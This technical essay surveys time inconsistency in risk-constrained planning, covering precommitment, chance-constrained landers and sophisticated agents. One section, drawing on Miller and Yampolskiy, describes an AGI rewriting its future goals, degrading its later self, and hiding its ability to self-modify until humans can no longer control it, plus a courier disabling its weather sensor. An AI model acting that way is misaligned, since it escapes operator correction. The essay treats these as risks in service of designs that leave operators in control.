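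A replacement robot can read the harm so far from a log, but not the remaining allowance, which depends on what the first robot would have done in branches that never occurred. Solving the original problem again may not recover it either, because the problem can have several correct solutions. The courier's limit, for example, can be divided into 0.08 in storms and 0.12 in clear weather, or 0.06 and 0.14. If one robot follows the first division in storms and another follows the second in clear weather, their allowances average 0.11, whereas either division alone averages 0.10. The first robot therefore has to pass on its remaining allowance.

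## Binding the agent to its first plan

An agent that tracks its remaining risk allowance can re-solve as often as it likes and still keep its plan. A designer can instead leave what the agent tracks unchanged and prevent it from departing from the plan. Strotz called this precommitment, in which a decision-maker removes or penalizes an option today that it would otherwise take tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always plans to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence whenever a chance to save arrives. An automatic deduction from wages removes the option of spending the money, and a penalty for early withdrawal makes spending it more expensive. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, mention promising a roommate $1,000 if one's room is still dirty tomorrow. The economist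 Thomas Schelling, who wrote about self-command in the 1980s, also discussed handing control to someone else, as when a drinker lets a friend hold the car keys.

An agent should give up no more reward to bind itself at the start than the difference between what it would earn by following its plan and what it will earn if it re-solves. For the weather courier, that is 7 − 5 = 2 units of reward, or 7.8 − 7.4 = 0.4 units if the courier may randomise.

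The saver only has to lose an option. The courier has to lose one in a storm, where it would otherwise speed up, and keep one in clear weather that its limit would rule out. Doing half of this is worse than doing nothing:

| What binds the courier | In a storm | In clear weather | Reward | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fast | Slow | 5 | 0.055 |
| A ban on going fast in storms | Slow | Slow | 4 | 0.03 |
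| Permission to exceed 0.10 in clear weather | Fast | Fast | 8 | 0.105 |
| Both | Slow | Fast | 7 | 0.08 |

A penalty of more than 2 for going fast in a storm works as well as a ban. But no penalty or bonus can get the agent to go fast in clear weather, because the safety limit rules that out however large the reward.

On the icy bridge, binding matters in a different way, because it lets the courier make the trip. Without binding, the courier will re-solve with a fresh limit on the hill, which brings its total crash risk to 0.172. If it foresees this, it can't set out without breaking its limit of 0.10.

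### Policy, price or outside control

A designer can bind a constrained agent by fixing its whole policy in advance, so the agent only looks up what to do. The designer can also set a fixed penalty for risk and let the agent replan with it, which keeps the plan consistent because the penalty stays the same whatever happens along the way. Alternatively, an outside party can apply the safety limit for the agent. For example, a dispatcher could plan for all weather and tell the courier which speed to use.

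If the model is right, all three give the courier a reward of 7 and a crash risk of 0.08. They come apart when something changes. The table below shows the crash risk when both the courier and the dispatcher learn of the change, and the dispatcher makes a new plan with the 0.10 limit:

| Change | Fixed policy | Fixed price of 50 | Dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All rewards double | 0.08 | 0.105 | 0.08 |
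| Only 20% of days are stormy | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.034 |
| Going fast in clear weather has a risk of 0.18, with the same reward | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.055 |

The fixed policy stays the same whatever the courier learns. The fixed penalty on risk responds to news about the danger of an action, but it is only correct for a particular scale of rewards. Doubling the rewards makes the courier go fast in all weather and break the limit. Of the three, only the dispatcher accounts for how often storms occur, and it has to watch and recalculate to do so.

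If nobody notices the change, the dispatcher is no safer than the others, but with a large fleet it can look for the change by counting crashes. It should expect about 80 in 1,000 trips under the original model and 110 if going fast in clear weather is as dangerous as in the last row. It also has less trouble remembering the other branches, since some of its couriers may be driving through storms while others have clear skies on the same day. It still has to plan for the whole fleet at once, because if it looks at one courier's weather and compares that trip alone with 0.10, it repeats the courier's mistake.

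### Computing the price of risk

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, show how to find a suitable price for a spacecraft that must land safely. Their planner minimises a cost while keeping the probability of ever entering an unsafe state at or below Δ. It first replaces that probability with the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller. For a given price λ, it then works backward from the last step:

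$$J_k(x)=\min_u\left\{g_k(x,u)+\lambda I_k(x)+\mathbb{E}\left[J_{k+1}(x')\mid x,u\right]\right\}.$$

Here g is the ordinary cost of a step, and I is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The planner also calculates r(λ), the expected number of unsafe steps under the resulting policy. Raising the price never raises r(λ), so the planner can search for the price at which r(λ) falls to Δ:

1. Solve the problem with a price of zero. If the policy meets the limit, use it.
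2. Find the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. If it exceeds Δ, report that the problem has no solution.
3. Otherwise, keep one price λ<sub>L</sub> that is too low and one price λ<sub>U</sub> that is high enough. Try a price between them, and let it replace whichever of the two it resembles.
4. Stop when (λ<sub>U</sub> − λ<sub>L</sub>)(Δ − r(λ<sub>U</sub>)) is small enough, and use the policy for λ<sub>U</sub>.

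The planner always returns the policy for the higher price, so the returned policy meets the limit. Its cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most λ<sub>U</sub>(Δ − r(λ<sub>U</sub>)). For the courier, the search approaches a price of 40 from above and returns the plan to go slow in storms and fast in clear weather. The bound on the lost reward is then 40 × 0.02 = 0.8, which is exactly what the courier could gain by randomising.

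In the Mars simulation, a lander can correct its projected landing point three times, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres, and each correction has a random error. The map is a 2-kilometre square of real Martian terrain with four million possible positions. Landing on a steep slope or a rock counts as failure, and the planner tries to minimise the distance the rover must then drive to reach its scientific targets.

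| Limit on failure | Price, in metres of driving | Failure risk of the policy | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.016% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

With a limit of 0.1%, the policy uses only about a sixth of the permitted risk. When the penalty on risk reaches about 800, the best destination jumps from the area around one scientific target to the area around another with fewer obstacles nearby. The risk then drops sharply, so no penalty gives a risk of exactly 0.1%. The unused risk matters little, because the bound shows that using it could shorten the drive by at most 0.67 metres.

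A designer shouldn't reuse these penalties elsewhere. Losing a Mars lander is far worse than driving 725 metres, but the penalty is set at that figure because it brings the risk to the right level on this map with this limit. On different terrain, the same penalty could permit far more risk, or far less.

Ono and colleagues applied the same method to a Moon landing with a failure limit of 10%, where the planner also chose the route from Earth. When the journey could take up to 100 days instead of 10, the lander could descend more steeply, with less spread in its possible landing points around the target, and the expected drive fell from 676.5 to 648.5 metres.

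In simulations of a simpler path-planning task, with 10,000 runs for each limit, the method failed in 8.05% of runs when the limit was 10%, 0.81% when it was 1%, and 0.06% when it was 0.1%. The unsafe-step approximation therefore makes the method only slightly more cautious than the limits require. But the method assumes that the planner knows the distribution of the disturbances, so the tests don't show how it would perform on a lander whose thrusters are less accurate than its designers thought.

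When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, the descent lasted 7 minutes and a signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so an operator on Earth could not have intervened. A lander can instead apply the safety limit itself, using a precomputed policy stored in a look-up table. Operators have more time to act before entry. For the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, they decided whether to correct the spacecraft's course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% and 96% respectively.

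### A temporary cap and an unknown tipping point

Sometimes an outside party can't write down a full policy or calculate a price, and can only impose a simple rule. Martimort and Guillouet (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, study a rule that caps a risky activity and can't be changed for a fixed period. Their example is Switzerland's 2017 vote to ban genetically modified crops for four years.

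In their model, a decision-maker chooses an activity level x at each moment and receives a benefit of

$$\zeta x-\tfrac12x^2,$$

which is highest at x = ζ. Past activity adds up to a stock, such as the amount of a pollutant in the atmosphere. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe becomes permanently more likely at every later moment, and further activity makes no difference to that risk. A catastrophe ends all benefits.

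If the decision-maker knows where the tipping point is, it keeps activity below ζ until the stock reaches that point, then raises activity to ζ because there is nothing left to protect. In an example in *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), ζ is 2. Activity starts at 0.59, falls to 0.20 as the stock approaches the tipping point, and then jumps to 2. The decision-maker has no reason to depart from this plan later, so a cap would only postpone benefits. The 2020 paper reaches the same conclusion for when the decision-maker doesn't know where the tipping point is but notices at once when the stock passes it.

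The decision-maker abandons its plan if it crosses the tipping point without noticing. As the stock grows, it thinks it more likely that the danger has already increased. It then expects to survive for less time, gives less weight to distant benefits, and chooses more activity than it had planned. Martimort and Guillouet prove that capping activity during an initial period helps when a decision-maker left to itself would start with high activity and reduce it as the stock grows, which happens when the tipping point is unlikely to lie near the start. But while the cap lasts, activity can't respond to changes in the stock.

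This inconsistency arises because the decision-maker in the 2020 analysis bases its later choices on the stock alone. Two decision-makers with the same stock may have survived for very different lengths of time, and long survival is evidence that the tipping point still lies ahead. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort add the survival probability to the state alongside the stock, and ordinary dynamic programming works again. A cap is therefore a substitute for tracking the survival probability, and a decision-maker that tracks it doesn't need one.

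Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, suggest that the record might be missing because power passes through a series of office-holders, each of whom starts with the same belief and ignores how long society has already survived. Suppose there is an even chance that the stock was past the tipping point from the start, and that catastrophes beyond that point occur once per decade on average. After two decades without a catastrophe, the probability that the stock was past the tipping point has fallen to about 0.12, but a new office-holder still uses 0.5.

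Whether a cap helps then depends on the direction of the bias. Office-holders who overestimate the probability that the tipping point lies behind them are too reckless, because they think the damage is already done. A brief cap at the start improves on their choices if the other possible tipping point is either close enough or far enough away. Office-holders who underestimate that probability may be too cautious, and then a minimum level of activity can be better than a maximum. A designer therefore needs to know the direction of the bias to choose between a cap and a floor.

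### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that an agent could do without locks and caps by resolving to follow its plan and then doing so. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains this approach, called resolute choice, with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. Someone is considering taking an addictive drug. Their first choice would be to take it for a while and stop before it does harm, their second to leave it alone, and their last to become addicted. Once they have started, though, they will prefer to continue rather than stop.

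A naive person starts, intending to stop, and becomes addicted. A sophisticated person foresees this and never starts. A resolute person starts and then stops as planned, even though they now prefer to continue. The resolute person therefore gets the outcome that all three wanted at first.

The obvious objection is that a resolute person acts against their present preference. If their resolve has changed what they want, they no longer face the conflict Hammond described. Otherwise, they are choosing what they now consider the worse option because of a ranking they have given up. Hammond held that an agent should value acts only by their consequences, and having once made a plan is not a consequence of stopping.

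The economist Mark Machina offered a reply for agents that face risk. Suppose a person has a 0.89 chance of receiving $1 million outright. Otherwise, they may choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Many people would plan to take the certain million, because then they can't end up with nothing. But some of them will prefer the gamble if they get to choose. Lotito reports that Machina argued the 0.89 chance still matters at that point, because the person has borne that risk and it is gone in the sense that they have consumed it. An agent that still counts that chance sticks to its plan, much as the courier does if it still counts the storm's 0.04 under a clear sky.

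Machina's reply shows that an agent can consistently count past risks, but not that an agent is mistaken if it stops caring about them.

The objection is much weaker when the limit belongs to the designer. The courier always prefers the higher reward, and only its reading of the limit changes. If the operator meant 0.10 as an average over all weather, a courier that applies it to a single stormy trip has misread its instructions. A courier that goes slow in the storm is then following its instructions, like a driver who would rather go faster but keeps to the speed limit.

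But the operator may instead have set the 0.10 limit to protect the people near each trip. In that case, the plan to take a risk of 0.12 in clear weather was wrong from the start, and nothing should bind the courier to it. The objection also applies if training has made the agent itself averse to any current risk above 0.10. In clear weather, binding such an agent to its plan makes it take a risk it now finds unacceptable, on the basis of an earlier calculation. The agent is then in the same position as Hammond's drug user, except that it now prefers safety. A designer has good reason not to train that preference away, because the earlier calculation may have been wrong.

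### Agents that bind themselves

An agent that foresees its preferences reversing has a reason to bind itself to its first plan, whether or not its designer wants it to. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence that divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. This discounting can make its preferences reverse as rewards come closer. On Monday, it plans to wait for a reward of 30 on Wednesday rather than take 16 on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes, it takes the 16.

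If the agent can rewrite its own goals on Monday, it can prevent this by changing the divisor to 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, and the agent waits for the 30. An agent that wants to carry out its present plans may therefore want to change the goals it will have later.

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that, besides rewriting its goals, the agent could force its later self to follow the plan, reduce that self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt that self's information so that it defers to the plan. An agent whose abilities grow slowly might also hide its capacity to modify itself until humans can no longer control it. Miller and Yampolskiy argue from incentives and report no experiments. They also note that an agent might leave its goals alone, for instance because its creators prevented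 such changes or because it dislikes changing its goals.

The incentive doesn't require superintelligence or unusual discounting. With a limit of 0.11, the courier would like to go fast in all weather, but it foresees that it will slow down whenever it sees a clear sky, which cuts its average reward from 8 to 5. If it can switch off its weather sensor before setting out, it will never see a clear sky, so it will go fast on every trip and stay within its limit as calculated from the start. Switching off the sensor raises the courier's average reward by 3 but leaves the operator with a robot that can't detect the weather.

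Some safety methods can accidentally create a similar incentive. An impact measure penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. The forum post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* describes a robot that earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The direct route takes eight steps but brings the robot closer to a red button, and the measure penalises the change in how easily the robot could press the red button. A 46-step detour reduces the penalty but delays the reward. If the robot can block its own moves toward the red button for several turns, it can take the direct route and avoid most of the penalty.

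The robot restricts its own choices in order to lower a measurement of what it could do. It isn't protecting its plan from a later change of mind, because it never wanted to press the red button. The post defines time inconsistency as a willingness to give something up to restrict one's later choices, which covers both this robot and the courier. So an operator who sees an agent disable one of its own abilities can't conclude that the agent expects to abandon its plan.

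### Leaving room for human correction

Locking a plan so that the agent can't change it can also stop the operator from changing it. Suppose the operator lowers the courier's limit from 0.10 to 0.05 before a trip, after the designer has bound the courier. With a locked policy, the crash risk stays at 0.08 until someone replaces the policy. With a fixed penalty, the operator can raise it above 60, and the courier will go slow in all weather, with a crash risk of 0.03. A dispatcher only has to make a new plan with the new limit.

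An agent is harder to correct if it built the restriction that holds it to its plan. It wanted a restriction that its later self couldn't remove, and the surest way to get one is to make it impossible for anyone to remove. If the operator can still remove it, the later self has a reason to persuade the operator to do so.

Rules that nobody can change may also outlive the reasons for them. Martimort and Guillouet note that Austria banned nuclear power in 1978, arguably before greenhouse gas emissions were a strong concern there, and later wrote the ban into its constitution.

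The safer design prevents the agent from re-solving its plan but leaves the operator free to change the limit or stop the task. Consistency then depends on the operator. An operator who learns that the bridge is more dangerous than the model assumed should change the plan, but one who grants a new risk allowance each time a courier crosses safely breaks the original limit, even if the designer has bound the courier to its plan.

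## Planning around one's own later choices

A sophisticated agent that is not bound to its plan treats its own later choices as outside its present control and picks its current action to suit them. The idea comes from a theory of how people spend and save.

### Strotz's consumer

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person with a fixed stock to consume between time 0 and time T. The person knows the future for certain, and at time τ values a consumption plan C at

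$$\Phi_\tau=\int_0^T\lambda(t-\tau)\,u(C(t),t)\,dt.$$

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming C(t) at date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away that date is, so only λ changes as time passes. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. He may value it because that day is his birthday, which belongs in u, or because the day is close, which belongs in λ.

Under the best plan, an extra unit of consumption has the same weighted value at every date, since otherwise the person could gain by moving a unit from one date to another. How the person divides consumption between two future dates therefore depends on the ratio of the dates' weights. For the plan to remain the best one, that ratio must stay the same as the dates draw nearer. Strotz shows that this requires λ(t) = k<sup>t</sup> for some constant k, which is exponential discounting.

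Suppose a person has 11 units of food for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, gets satisfaction ln C from eating C units in a day, and weights satisfaction t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. With logarithmic satisfaction the best amounts are proportional to the weights, so the person plans to eat 6, 3 and 2 units. On Tuesday 5 units remain and the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the person eats 3.33 units instead of the planned 3 and leaves 1.67 for Wednesday.

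Strotz's result also covers problems with complicated constraints, provided the constraints depend on the present date only through what has already happened. His consumer's budget meets this condition because the consumer subtracts past spending. If a courier applies a fresh risk limit of 0.10 at every step, the limit doesn't meet the condition, because it covers only the risk still ahead. The courier can therefore be inconsistent without discounting anything.

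### The best plan that the person will follow

Strotz proposed that a person who cannot precommit should choose "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". To find that plan, he replaced the person's discount function λ(t) with the exponential function k<sup>t</sup> that falls at the same rate at zero delay, so that k = e<sup>λ′(0)</sup>. His derivation lets the person rearrange consumption within each short interval but holds the interval's total fixed.

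The economist Robert Pollak corrected this step in 1968. A person who cannot bind their future choices can still decide how much to consume now, and their later choices will depend on how much is left. In the food example, the person can predict on Monday that on Tuesday they will eat two thirds of whatever remains. The best amount for Monday is then 6, followed by 3.33 and 1.67, which are the same amounts the naive person ate. Pollak proved that the naive person and the person who predicts their later choices always consume the same amounts when satisfaction is logarithmic, although in general the amounts differ.

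Strotz's own solution can be far from correct. One example uses the same discount function and logarithmic satisfaction, but measures time in years and has a stock that must last ten. Under his exponential substitute, the person starts by consuming at a rate that would use up the stock in a year, whereas the correct starting rate is about 42% of the stock per year. At Strotz's rate, a unit saved is worth about 2.4 times as much as a unit consumed, even allowing for how later selves will spend it, so the person would not follow the plan.

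Economists now describe this as a game in which the agent at each time is a separate player, or self. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no self can gain by changing its action while the later selves keep to their rules. If the task has a last step, the agent can look for an equilibrium by working out what the last self will do in every situation, then the self before it, and so on back to the start.

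An equilibrium may not exist if each self's choice can depend only on the current state. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, recount that Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari constructed a simple example, a game with a finite horizon, in 1973. Ties can cause the problem. Suppose a robot decides in the morning how much battery charge to leave for the afternoon. In the afternoon it will drive fast if more than half the charge is left and slowly if less than half is left, and at exactly half it is indifferent. The morning self wants to leave as much charge as it can without causing fast driving. If the afternoon self drives fast at 50%, the morning self has no best choice, because it must leave less than 50% but can always get closer to it. If the afternoon self drives slowly at 50%, leaving 50% is best. But a different morning may lead to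 the same 50% and require the opposite tie-break, and then no rule based on the charge alone works for both.

Steven Goldman's *Consistent Plans* (1980) gave conditions under which an equilibrium does exist. Ekeland and Lazrak report that his result for finite horizons allows choices to depend on history, so the afternoon robot could break the tie according to what happened in the morning. Bernheim and Ray's *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty* (1986) considered only rules based on the current state and showed that uncertainty about production can remove the problem over a finite horizon. Intuitively, chance makes the agent unlikely to face an exact tie.

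Planning around one's own later choices can also produce many equilibria. Ekeland and Lazrak study a series of governments that each decide how much to save, and find a continuous range of possible long-run levels of capital. How much one government should save depends on what it expects its successors to do, and more than one set of expectations can prove correct if every government acts on it. Two agents with the same goals and the same model could therefore settle on different plans.

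### Adding a safety limit

Suppose every self has the same limit δ on the probability of harm from its own position onward, and harm ends the task. Let V̂ and R̂ be the expected reward and the risk that will result from the later selves' choices. The self at step t in state s then solves

$$\max_a\; r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\hat V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\hat R_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\right]\le\delta,$$

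where c is the probability that the action causes harm at once, and R̂ is zero after harm has occurred. A naive agent has the same limit, but it also chooses the later actions in its calculation, as if it could enforce them.

Foresight makes no difference to the weather courier, because the courier makes its only decision after seeing the weather. Foresight could help only if the courier had an earlier decision to make, such as whether to switch off its weather sensor before setting out.

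The racing car from Huang and colleagues does have an earlier decision to make. It can take each of two curves either slowly and safely or fast with a 10% chance of crashing, and its limit on the chance of a crash is 10%. Suppose speed is worth 5 units of reward on the first curve and 3 on the second, after accounting for the possible loss from a crash there.

| Agent | First curve | Second curve | Expected reward | Crash risk |
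|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Fast | Slow | 5 | 0.10 |
| Naive | Fast | Fast | 7.7 | 0.19 |
| Sophisticated | Slow | Fast | 3 | 0.10 |

The sophisticated car predicts that it will take the second curve fast no matter how much risk it has already taken, so it saves its whole risk allowance for that curve. It meets the limit but takes the risk on the wrong curve.

A sophisticated agent can take no risk on the first leg if its later self will use the full risk limit, δ, on the second. If the first leg has a risk of p, the total risk is p + (1 − p)δ, which exceeds δ unless p is zero. The same argument applies with more legs, so if every leg offers a worthwhile way to use the full δ, the agent takes no risk until the last one, even if risk there gains far less than it would have earlier. The agent can take some risk early if its later self will use less than δ. For example, if the greatest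 risk available on the second leg is 0.04, a first leg with a risk of up to 0.0625 fits within a limit of 0.10.

The courier can't avoid the early risk of 0.08 on the icy bridge, so no acceptable plan includes the trip unless something binds the courier to a low speed on the hill. Haviv's agent has no acceptable plan at all, because it will choose b at y and has no earlier choice that could prevent this.

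A sophisticated agent can sometimes find a route on which even its later self's riskiest choice would keep the total risk within the limit. Suppose there is a longer road down from the bridge, where driving at top speed has a crash risk of 0.02. The total risk is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 0.0984, so the courier can set out. It would take this road even if driving slowly down the hill were quicker and equally safe.

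The equilibrium preserves the original limit as long as the first self has an acceptable plan and predicts its later choices correctly, because the first self applies the limit to what the agent will actually do. Later selves may give themselves fresh allowances, but the first self has already counted the risks they will take. If the prediction is wrong, the limit is no longer guaranteed to hold. A courier that expects to take a risk of 0.02 on the hill but then takes 0.10 ends up with a total risk of 0.172, the same as the naive courier.

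Suppose a gust could carry a drone to a place where its lowest possible risk is 0.15. A rule that every self must meet a limit of 0.10 would exclude any plan that might lead there, however unlikely the gust. A designer could instead let a self with no acceptable action take the safest one, and have earlier selves include its 0.15 risk when calculating their own. The drone would then still meet the limit at the start, but would exceed it if the gust carried it to that place.

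### A limit on dividends

As far as Christensen and Lindensjö (2019) know, their paper *Moment constrained optimal dividends* is the first to apply this game to a control problem whose inconsistency comes from a constraint. An insurance company's surplus grows on average but fluctuates at random, and the company goes bankrupt if the surplus reaches zero. Its owner wants to maximize the expected total of discounted dividends. Without a limit on the number of payments, the best policy is to pay out whatever exceeds a certain level, which means making infinitely many tiny payments once the surplus reaches that level. The constraint therefore limits the expected discounted number of payments to 1/k.

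The precommitted and equilibrium policies have the same form. When the surplus reaches an upper level h, the company pays out enough to bring it down to a lower level l. For a surplus x no higher than h, the expected discounted number of payments and the value of the policy are

$$N(x)=\frac{g(x)}{g(h)-g(l)},\qquad J(x)=(h-l)\,N(x).$$

In their example, g(x) = e<sup>0.309x</sup> − e<sup>−4.309x</sup>. The exponents follow from average growth of 0.06, a variance of 0.03 and a discount rate of 0.02.

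To find the precommitted policy, Christensen and Lindensjö charge the company a fixed cost for each payment and adjust that cost until N at the starting surplus equals the limit. The cost acts as a penalty for risk, and its correct size depends on the starting surplus. For the equilibrium, they treat the company at each level of surplus as a separate decision-maker and set three conditions. The policy must meet the limit from every level, and no decision-maker may gain by briefly postponing a payment or by making a different payment that the limit permits. In the solution, N(h) equals the limit and the value has a slope of 1 just below h, which means that an extra unit kept in the company there is worth as much as a unit paid out.

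In this example, the limit is 2 payments and the starting surplus is 0.541. The naive company continually re-solves the problem with a fresh limit of 2.

| Company | Pays at a surplus of | Pays down to | Value | Payments, from the start | Payments, recalculated at the upper level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 1.85 | 0.77 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 3.27 |
| Naive | 2.63 | 0.60 | 1.95 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
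| Equilibrium | 1.99 | 0.38 | 1.89 | 1.17 | 2.00 |

The precommitted company's count rises from 2.00 to 3.27 for the same reason that the courier's risk changes when it survives the bridge. At the start, the company might go bankrupt before its surplus reaches 1.85, and any payment is some way off. Together, these facts multiply the count by 0.61. Neither applies once the surplus reaches 1.85.

Being consistent leaves the equilibrium company with a value about 13% below the precommitted value, and it uses little more than half of the payments it was allowed. More surprisingly, it does worse than the naive company. A policy of paying down to 0.50 whenever the surplus reaches 2.40 would also meet the limit from every level, and it would be worth 1.96. But at a surplus of 2.30, a self that expects the others to follow this policy values waiting at 3.69 and paying at once at 3.70, so it pays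 early. The same incentive lowers the upper level until it reaches 1.99. The naive company waits because it wrongly expects to follow a better policy in future, and waiting is the first step of that policy.

A sophisticated agent can therefore gain from losing options. If a regulator banned dividends while the surplus was below 2.40, the equilibrium company's value would rise from 1.89 to 1.96. Vigna (2021), in *Tail optimality and preferences consistency for intertemporal optimization problems*, cites a similar result for investors who want a high average return with little variance, who in some cases do better in equilibrium when they face extra constraints.

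If the limit on the expected number of dividend payments is below 1, a company can meet it from every surplus level only by never paying, because the expected number is at least 1 at the moment of any payment. A precommitted company that starts with a low surplus can still plan to pay, because its surplus may never reach the upper level. As in the bridge example, a sophisticated agent can do nothing useful under a limit that a precommitted agent could meet from the start.

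### A limit on expected time

In *On the time consistent solution to optimal stopping problems with expectation constraint*, Christensen, Klein and Schultz (2024) study an agent that decides when to stop a random process and collect a payoff, with a limit on the expected time until it stops. Such a limit allows what they call sacrificial strategies, in which the agent stops early in some runs to save time for others. For example, if half the sites look promising, a drilling team limited to an average of 10 days per site could abandon each poor site at once and spend 20 days on each promising one.

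If the team looks only ahead at a poor site, however, it has a fresh 10 days and some chance of finding something, so it would rather keep drilling and abandon some other site later. If it reasons this way every morning, it may never leave.

To find an equilibrium, Christensen and colleagues require the expected remaining time to be no more than T from every state. This includes the starting state, so the original limit still holds. As a result, no site can have an expected 20 days of drilling, however promising it is. They also find that in general there is no equilibrium in which the agent either certainly stops or certainly continues in each state. They therefore let the agent stop at random, at a rate that depends on the state. Randomising helps a precommitted agent use its whole limit, but here it may be necessary for any stable plan to exist.

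### General theory and learned equilibria

Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, develop a theory for agents whose goals depend on their current state, such as an investor who judges gains relative to present wealth. At time t and state x, the agent values a control α at

$$J(t,x,\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_t^T f(s,x,X_s,\alpha_s)\,ds+\xi(x,X_T)\right].$$

The x inside f and ξ is the agent's reference point. When the agent reconsiders later, it replaces x with its new state, which shifts its goals. The current self judges what later selves will do by its own reference point, so an ordinary value function is not enough to find the equilibrium. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo therefore track a family of values, one for each reference point. They characterise the equilibrium with equations that start from the values at the end of the task. Their theory also covers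 non-exponential discounting if the state includes time.

This criterion has no separate safety limit, but its formula could include a risk penalty that changes with the agent's state, by setting f to the reward minus λ(x) times the harm. The weather courier behaves much like this when it re-solves, with a penalty of zero in a storm and a high penalty under a clear sky. But an agent with a limit doesn't know these penalties in advance. They depend on what its later selves will do, so the agent would have to find the penalties and the equilibrium together.

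An agent can also learn an equilibrium by trial and error. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, point out that the usual training methods rely on Bellman's principle. In ordinary policy iteration, an algorithm repeatedly evaluates its current policy and improves it. When goals shift over time, a change that looks better from one time step can make the policy worse from another, so the standard proof that each round improves the policy fails.

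Their method, backward policy iteration, works from the last step to the first, so it settles later choices before the earlier ones that depend on them. They proved that it reaches an equilibrium policy in a finite number of rounds. They also derived two training algorithms, one similar to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and one that trains a separate network to choose actions. In 2021 they tested both on a problem in which an investor trades off the mean of final wealth against its variance, and examined whether training converged.

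Neither the method's objective nor these experiments included a safety limit. To add one, a designer would have to train separate estimates of the reward and the risk that result from the later selves' choices. An error in the reward estimate makes the agent less effective, but an error in the risk estimate can break the safety guarantee, as it does for the courier that underestimates its own speed on the hill.

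### Staying optimal and staying true to one's preferences

Vigna separates two properties that people often combine under the name of time consistency. A plan is tail-optimal at a later time if the rest of it is still the best plan from there. An agent is preferences-consistent at a later time if the action it takes is the first action of a best plan from there, judged by its original criterion. The agent need not carry out the rest of that plan. With ordinary dynamic programming, the two properties hold together at all times. Vigna analyses criteria that contain a non-linear function of an expectation, such as variance, and finds that each type of agent gives up something:

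| Agent | Plan is tail-optimal | Agent is preferences-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Only at the start | Only at the start |
| Naive | Generally never | Always |
| Equilibrium | Generally never | Generally never |

Despite the last row, the equilibrium agent has both properties for a different problem. The variance-averse investor's equilibrium policy is also the best policy for someone who maximises the expectation of −e<sup>−2αX</sup>, where X is final wealth and α is the original penalty on variance. Vigna concludes that consistent planning amounts to a change of preferences. The change can be large. If the risky asset's average excess return is 0.4 times its volatility and ten years remain, the naive investor holds about five times as much of it as the equilibrium investor, though the gap closes as the final date approaches.

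Vigna's definitions also help to compare agents under a safety limit, although her theorems don't cover constraints. The naive racing car is preferences-consistent at both curves and still has a crash risk of 0.19, so preferences-consistency does not protect an operator. The sophisticated car is not preferences-consistent at the first curve, because it drives slowly there when the best plan within the limit begins fast. At the second curve it has no later choices to predict, so it does what the naive car does.

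Both definitions assume that the later problem is the original one restarted from the current state. For a safety limit, restarting means resetting the risk allowance, and the designer chooses whether to do that. If the car's state instead includes its remaining allowance, the car reaches the second curve with none left. Driving slowly there is then both what it originally planned and the best plan from that point. The car earns 5, the same as the precommitted car, with a crash risk of 0.10.

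## Rewriting the limit so that it holds at every point

Carrying a risk allowance, binding the agent and planning around its later choices all leave the operator's limit unchanged. But if the limit is badly written, even the best plan under it may not be worth keeping, and in that case the designer should change the limit.

### An almost unlimited allowance for an unlikely branch

Chong and colleagues raise this doubt with "squander or save", the lottery example that Chow and Pavone later worked out for a winning probability of 0.1. Chong and colleagues leave the probability of winning, ε, open. A winner who squanders the money is certain to go bankrupt, a loser who saves has a bankruptcy risk of 0.2, and the overall risk must not exceed 0.3. If losers save, the risk w that the plan can give to winners satisfies

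$$\varepsilon w+(1-\varepsilon)\,0.2\le 0.3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\le 0.2+\frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

A winner's allowance is 0.6 if ε is 1/4, 1 if ε is 1/8, and 10.2 if ε is 1/100. No probability exceeds 1, so the limit doesn't restrict winners once ε is 1/8 or less. Chong and colleagues put this threshold at 1/11, where their formula for the residual limit, 0.1(1 − 1/ε), reaches −1. But that formula measures the margin below 0.3, and a winner who is certain to go bankrupt exceeds 0.3 by only 0.7, so the threshold is 1/8, where the formula reaches −0.7.

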